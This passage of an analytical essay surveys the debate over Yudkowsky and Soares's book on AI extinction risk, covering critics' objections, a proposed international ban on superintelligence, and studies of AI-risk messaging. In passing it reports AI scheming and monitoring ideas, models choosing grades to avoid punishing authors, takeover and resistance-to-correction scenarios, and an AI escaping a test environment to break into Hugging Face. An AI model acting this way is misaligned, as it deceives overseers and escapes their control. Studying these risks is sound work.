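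Mowshowitz also answered that a large chance of losing is reason enough not to build superintelligence. This is a good argument for caution, but it does not support the title's claim that everyone would die. Kraus later returned to the question of who would win, proposing that cheap language models could monitor a stronger AI's memory and messages for signs of scheming. He also pointed out that billions of other capable AIs might exist by then. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those AIs could conspire together and leave humans out, which again assumes that people have failed to align them.

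The premises of the argument also form a chain, and an AI's backup plans can't make up for a false premise. *Book Review*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, makes this point by listing five things that must all be true: AIs develop preferences, the preferences conflict with human values, the AI tries to remove humanity, it succeeds, and people can't learn to prevent this by trial and error. If the five were independent and each were 90% likely, the conclusion would be 59% likely. At 70% each, it would be 17% likely. For the conclusion to be 98% likely, each would have to be about 99.6% likely. Modest disagreements about individual premises can therefore produce very different levels of alarm.

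Nostream reached the estimate of 10% to 20% in a similar way, arguing that any one of several differences from the book's picture would lower the risk. Mowshowitz called this a "conjunction fallacy fallacy", meaning that blocking one path to disaster does not prevent disaster if other paths remain. He has a point, since AI could end badly without an AI turning on humanity. But not all of those other disasters would kill everyone, so they support his wish to hold off more than they support the claim in the book's title.

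The Changing Lanes reviewer thought the weakest part of the argument was the claim that capable AIs must come to want things. A navigation system might find its way around a closed road without wanting to arrive, just as a chess program protects its queen without wanting to keep it. This objection is aimed at a stronger claim than Yudkowsky and Soares make, because they use "want" in a sense that applies to a chess program. That leaves open whether an AI would protect its goals from people trying to change them.

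The reviewer has since shifted a little. A preface to the reposted *Book Review* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models graded the same transcripts under two conditions. When the models believed that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, about 74% of their grades were positive. When they believed that a positive grade would do so, only 3% were. The reviewer concluded that the models were choosing grades by their expected consequences, which was "not yet a goal" but a step towards one. The experiment weakens the objection but doesn't show that the models would resist correction.

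### Objections that Mowshowitz partly accepts

Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, thought Collier had misdescribed the authors' views but was close to a better criticism. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from village idiot to Einstein almost instantly. Ladish called this understandable at the time but "quite wrong", and suggested that AIs in between might help researchers with alignment. The extra time is also one of Mowshowitz's reasons for hope, though he does not expect it to last decades. Wildeford also thought Collier's focus on the intelligence explosion missed the point, and he considered the book overconfident.

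Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to be useful and still safe. The Riemann proof makes the problem of recognizing a correct solution more worrying. A computer could check that proof line by line, and Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If nobody can test alignment so definitely, AI may speed up work on better AI more than work on alignment.

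Mowshowitz says "probably" because alignment might be easier than the book claims. In an exchange he quotes in the first roundup, Yudkowsky says that an AI will not let anyone correct it if its makers get its deepest aim wrong. Janus replies that evidence from recent models suggests they could get it close enough, but has no explanation for this and calls the reason "grace". John Pressman makes a more specific argument. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought nobody could give a machine a flexible representation of human values before it was too powerful to correct. Language models offer a way to do that, and Pressman counts this as roughly half of the alignment problem. He argues that if the problem were really impossible, nobody would have made any progress on it.

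Mowshowitz wrote that Pressman overstates his case and presents it in a "hostile and esoteric manner", though he saw something important in it. Pressman objected that the section on him was angrier than those on much worse arguments. He said he had left most of his case unwritten because he wanted to wait until he could state it rigorously. Mowshowitz conceded that his reaction had misfired in some ways, but still thought Pressman's review expressed anger and hostility. It is hard to see how Mowshowitz could have judged an argument that is still largely unwritten. Even Pressman expects people to fail on the present course.

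Michael Nielsen's main worry was that even a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners told it would be destabilising at best and fatal at worst. Mowshowitz agreed, and noted that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to regard this as a problem they would love to have. Nielsen's point strengthens the case against building superintelligence, but it also means solving alignment would not be enough.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, praised the first two parts of the book but expected the world to change in important ways before superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz asked what those changes would be. Kraus later named several, including job losses, deepfake scams and bioterrorism, any of which might lead governments to act. Kraus also found it implausible that an AI with Sable's abilities would appear in a world with no meaningful AI regulation, or that nobody would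 suspect it of starting a plague. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says assessing that claim would take a book of its own.

| Objection | Mowshowitz's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The argument needs an intelligence explosion (Collier) | Rejected | Collier withdrew it |
| It needs a jump in ability (Collier, MacAskill) | Rejected | Still open; Kraus and Barnett and colleagues renewed it |
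| Evolution is a poor guide to AI training (MacAskill) | Rejected | Still open |
| AIs have shown no malice (Marcus) | Rejected | Fails, since indifference is enough |
| A long chain means long odds (Marcus) | Rejected | Partly right; retries help, but less if failures share a cause |
| Human-level AIs could help in time (Ladish) | Largely accepted | Still open |
| Alignment may be easier (Janus, Pressman) | Partly accepted | Still open; much of the case is unwritten |
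| An obedient superintelligence is dangerous too (Nielsen) | Accepted | Strengthens the case against building one |

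## Disputes over the title, the ban and how to speak about AI risk

### Whether the title is too confident

Several critics who share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about AI thought the book hurt its cause by claiming too much. Mowshowitz agrees that the authors are overconfident, but he thinks people should say what they believe, and he argues that the book is "careful not to rely upon this overconfidence". His second roundup draws on a longer defence, *The title is reasonable* (2025), in which Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, answers three complaints.

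Some people said the authors were exaggerating. Arnold called this plainly false, because the authors' years of consistent writing show that they literally believe the title. He quoted the book's online supplement, which compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A miracle cure is possible, but nobody would expect the person shouting to mention it.

Others said the authors were wildly overconfident and would make the whole field lose its credibility. Arnold is less confident than the authors, putting the chance that everyone would die at about 60% and the chance of a catastrophe with no recovery at about 80%. But he saw no obvious mistakes in their reasoning, and he thought many critics did not disagree with the title claim, which covers only superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding. A critic who expects understanding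 to improve enormously before superintelligence is built can accept that claim.

Arnold sympathized most with people who disliked seeing the most extreme view get the most attention. He told them to argue publicly for whatever they thought was true, though he later added that careful claims are at a disadvantage against sensational ones. He also thought a bias towards assuming things will be fine works in the opposite direction.

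Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed Arnold's narrow reading of the title in the comments. He said the authors clearly mean something broader, that everyone will die on the current path unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. He expects weaker AIs to do huge amounts of research before anyone builds superintelligence, so the methods in use by then may look nothing like today's. Arnold conceded that people could reasonably disagree about how different the methods would have to be. This weakens his defence, because if almost any large improvement in understanding puts a case outside the title's claim, the claim is easier to accept but predicts less about what AI companies will do.

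In his comments on *The title is reasonable*, Soares defended the word "everyone". He said he would count it as death if an AI changed humans as much as people changed wolves into dogs, or if it sold digital copies of people to aliens. He thought listing such exceptions would only confuse a general audience. Greenblatt was happy to call forced uploading death too, but he thought an AI that took over might well leave some people alive in the ordinary sense. He guessed there was a 30% chance that a takeover would kill literally every human. He still expected it to kill most of them, so the dispute is much more about whether the title is accurate than about how bad a takeover would be.

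Soares also found it "surprising and sad" that so many people who worry about AI had responded by defending their own plans or theories. He wanted them to use the attention to say that the world should stop, even if they had more hope than he did. The writer Aella, whom Mowshowitz flags as biased, made the same complaint, comparing these people to scientists whose colleague writes a book to warn the public about an approaching asteroid. They reply that the book isn't very good and that the asteroid is 20% slower than he says.

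The comparison assumes that everyone agrees the asteroid will hit, but Will MacAskill puts the risk at roughly 1% to 10%, while the book's online supplement calls it overwhelmingly more likely that superintelligence would kill everyone. Aella's other request, that reviewers begin by saying they are worried too, is fairer. Clara Collier did disclose in Asterisk that she worries about superintelligent AI, and MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". But Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought from MacAskill's review that MacAskill wanted governments to sit back and let companies race. MacAskill replied that this was wrong, though he was somewhat sympathetic to the charge that his tone had not matched his concern. He said he was happy to call the current situation crazy and to say that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable.

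Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research answered the complaint about allies more directly, telling Bensinger that much weaker claims, such as that the situation is dangerous and governments should get involved, matter most for decisions. But the book centres on a much stronger claim, which he and MacAskill think it fails to justify, so he thought it reasonable for reviewers to respond to that claim. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, argued similarly that a claim of risk above 20% is easy to defend and supports many of the same conclusions, whereas a thoughtful reader can easily attack a claim of risk above 98%, which he took the authors to be defending.

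Collier argued that the details matter because slightly different stories about how AI might take over call for different research and policies. In her view, the book's "draconian chip monitoring proposals" follow from specific beliefs, such as that the danger will come from a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter.

### What the ban would require

The book proposes that international monitoring start at a very low threshold, possibly anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Owners could keep larger clusters if inspectors could check their use, though some people in the debate have described the proposal as a ban on owning more than eight chips. The book also proposes outlawing research that would bring superintelligence closer. As a last resort, governments would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

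The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors say they are not policymakers and offer it only as an illustration. Its *Article V Chip Consolidation* sets the threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, partly to fit the draft's limits on training.

In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale, although people could keep using existing ones. Any cluster of more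 than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms could make AI more capable without more chips, the agreement would also restrict some research. Members would use sanctions and similar pressure against countries that refused to join, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, and they describe how governments could build up to it in stages. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, harm to financial markets and some added risk of authoritarian rule. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum put more weight on the authoritarian risk. He argued that controlling AI chips is unlike controlling uranium, because people use the chips for so many ordinary purposes, and that whoever controlled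 the world's supply would have enormous power. Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than their proposal does.

Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that people who worry about mass unemployment or war could support a halt without worrying about AI takeover. Their case therefore does not depend on near-certain extinction. This is close to what Shlegeris wanted the book to emphasise. MacAskill had said he knew of nobody who both thought the risk was only 10% and believed a global moratorium was the only workable way to reduce it. Scher and colleagues don't hold that view themselves, since they think companies are not on track to solve alignment, but they invite others to adopt something like it.

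### Large demands and small ones

A blogger called Nomads Vagabonds in effect accepted the first two parts of the book but strongly opposed the third, where the authors make their demands. In Mowshowitz's summary, the blogger thought that people who expect an apocalypse should compromise to win. They should ask only for policies inside the Overton window, the range that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to discuss, because even a 1% reduction in risk is worth having. The blogger compared the authors to a watchman who expects dragons but turns down every cheap defence and insists on the strongest.

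Mowshowitz answered that this is "a math problem" that depends on whether the cheap defences stop dragons. Yudkowsky and Soares think measures inside the Overton window would hardly change the outcome, so they would rather take a small chance on something that works.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments have a 50% chance of adopting a modest measure that cuts the risk by 10 percentage points. Asking for it cuts the risk by 5 points on average. A ban that would cut the risk by 80 points but has a 2% chance of adoption averages 1.6 points, so the modest measure is the better bet. If the modest measure cuts the risk by only 1 point, it averages 0.5 points and the ban is better. The two are equal when the modest measure cuts the risk by 3.2 points. People who agree about what governments are likely to do can therefore still disagree about what to ask them for, because they disagree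 about how much the modest measure would cut the risk.

By the same calculation, the authors' confidence matters more than Mowshowitz allows. Someone who puts the risk at 10% cannot expect a ban to cut it by more than 10 points. If the ban has a 2% chance of adoption, the expected reduction is at most 0.2 points, less than even the weaker version of the modest measure. Such a person could still agree with Scher and colleagues that a ban would be desirable, but would have much less reason to campaign for one.

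The sum also leaves out how one demand affects the other. If calls for a ban lowered the chance of the 10-point measure from 50% to 34%, they would cancel the 1.6 points expected from the ban. If they raised it to 60%, they would add a point. Mowshowitz suggests in his maths problem that a demand outside the Overton window might help the world take other actions. Arnold expects this too. He compares the authors and more moderate campaigners to Malcolm X and Martin Luther King, and says a moderate could point to Yudkowsky and then ask for "some serious coordination" instead.

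Mowshowitz adds that demands outside the Overton window have often succeeded, for good and ill, and gives Communism, Fascism and the abolition of slavery as examples. These examples show that such demands can succeed, but not how often they fail. He also knows that opponents will try to tie every critic of AI to the most extreme demand, but he thinks they would invent an extremist if they couldn't find one.

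He advises people who, like him, put more hope in smaller measures to work for those measures while saying they would support the larger demand.

### The charge of distraction

MacAskill offered the main evidence that a large demand can hurt smaller ones. In 2024 he tried to persuade someone who took AI takeover very seriously, and who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, to start funding it. The conversation failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and was annoyed by an idea they considered hopeless. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big part of the reason. This is one conversation from before the book came out, and the link to Yudkowsky is unconfirmed, but the maths problem needs to include losses of this kind.

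MacAskill favoured an "everything and the kitchen sink" strategy. He thought many technical and political measures would each help a little, some of them easy, and that people should push for most of them now. He feared the book would draw people away from this work, make them careless about concentrating power, or convince them that everything is hopeless, but he was "pretty agnostic" about whether the authors' campaign did more good than harm. He disagreed with the authors about more than tactics, since he wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later but leaned towards thinking that slightly faster progress at present was mildly good.

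Mowshowitz gave this argument little attention. He replied "Well, not with that attitude" to the objection that the ban was unlikely, and dismissed the point about distraction as a standard one. He also said, without explaining why, that MacAskill's piecemeal alternatives would not work technically.

He was much harsher about Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic. On Twitter, Robinson thanked the authors for bringing AI safety to a wide audience but said they were wrong to treat doom as inevitable. He cited forecasters and AI researchers who in 2022 estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.4% to 3%. He argued that accepting uncertainty leaves room for AI's benefits, and that thinking only about extinction makes people overlook dangers such as mass surveillance and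 authoritarian power grabs.

Mowshowitz replied that the book makes a conditional prediction, that uncertainty is no reason to press ahead for the benefits, and that preventing extinction does not conflict with preventing other harms. The first two replies are sound, because the book says several times that people can avoid the disaster by not building superintelligence, and waiting would only postpone the benefits. Robinson wrote that most people would not accept even a 0.3% chance of their loved ones dying, which on his own figures is an argument for waiting. He also cited a study that found no link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts, which weakens the low estimates he relied on.

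The rest of Mowshowitz's answer is about Robinson himself. He said the thread read like "workshopped corporate speak", saw it as part of a strategy to gain respectability, power and donations, and doubted that Robinson had read the book. Robinson did not answer when people asked whether he had. His silence is weak evidence that he hadn't, and nothing else in the roundup supports Mowshowitz's guesses about Robinson's motives. Mowshowitz nevertheless lowered his expectations of Anthropic's behaviour because of the thread.

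Researchers had already tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individuals from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In two of the experiments, people who read the extinction items rated AI as more capable of causing such a disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

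Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first study, people who read the extinction items rated AI's capability to cause present harms 0.18 points higher, but there was no clear effect on this rating in the third. In the second study, people who read those items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that just missed significance after correction for the number of tests. This drop did not recur in the third and largest study. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

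Mowshowitz had used these results before the book came out, writing in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments support him on ordinary readers who have just seen a few headlines, but MacAskill was worried about donors and campaigners, who have limited money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

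### Tests of the message

The most direct test of the book's argument came at a talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, which consisted of a short talk, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people. The average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

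Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. This fits Soares's view that the book is more effective with the public than with people who already know the debate, but the groups are tiny. The audience had also chosen to attend, and began with estimates far above the 5% median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. There was no comparison group, the second survey came straight after the event, and one of the two researchers had written the book.

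*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from a broader sample. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers named the book's title as the kind of statement most people would probably dismiss, because reminders of death make people defensive. They took that explanation from earlier psychology research and did not test the title itself. Their method also ranks messages only against each other, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade some people.

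How people argue for extinction risk also seems to matter. In an older survey, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised people's estimates of the risk more than arguments about dangerous new agents, the kind the book relies on. An appeal to expert opinion lowered their estimates.

Experts' warnings also had limited effect in focus groups in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In July, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced these with an account of how OpenAI's AI had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People who had thought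 of catastrophe as conjecture now found it plausible. The researchers also changed other parts of the script and published no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the incident.

Engagious also found in July that people supported six specific policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. This supports Shlegeris and MacAskill, at least for modest measures. None of the six was a worldwide ban, although most of the conservative men who feared China would ignore American rules wanted a binding international agreement.

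### Politics since the book

Demands to ban superintelligence have become more common since September 2025. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement late that year calling for a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law.

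No known account credits the book with the bill. MIRI's report of influence on unnamed members of Congress is too vague to connect the book to the bill, and the Hugging Face break-in came only two months before the bill. A law that bound only American companies would fall well short of what the authors want. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.
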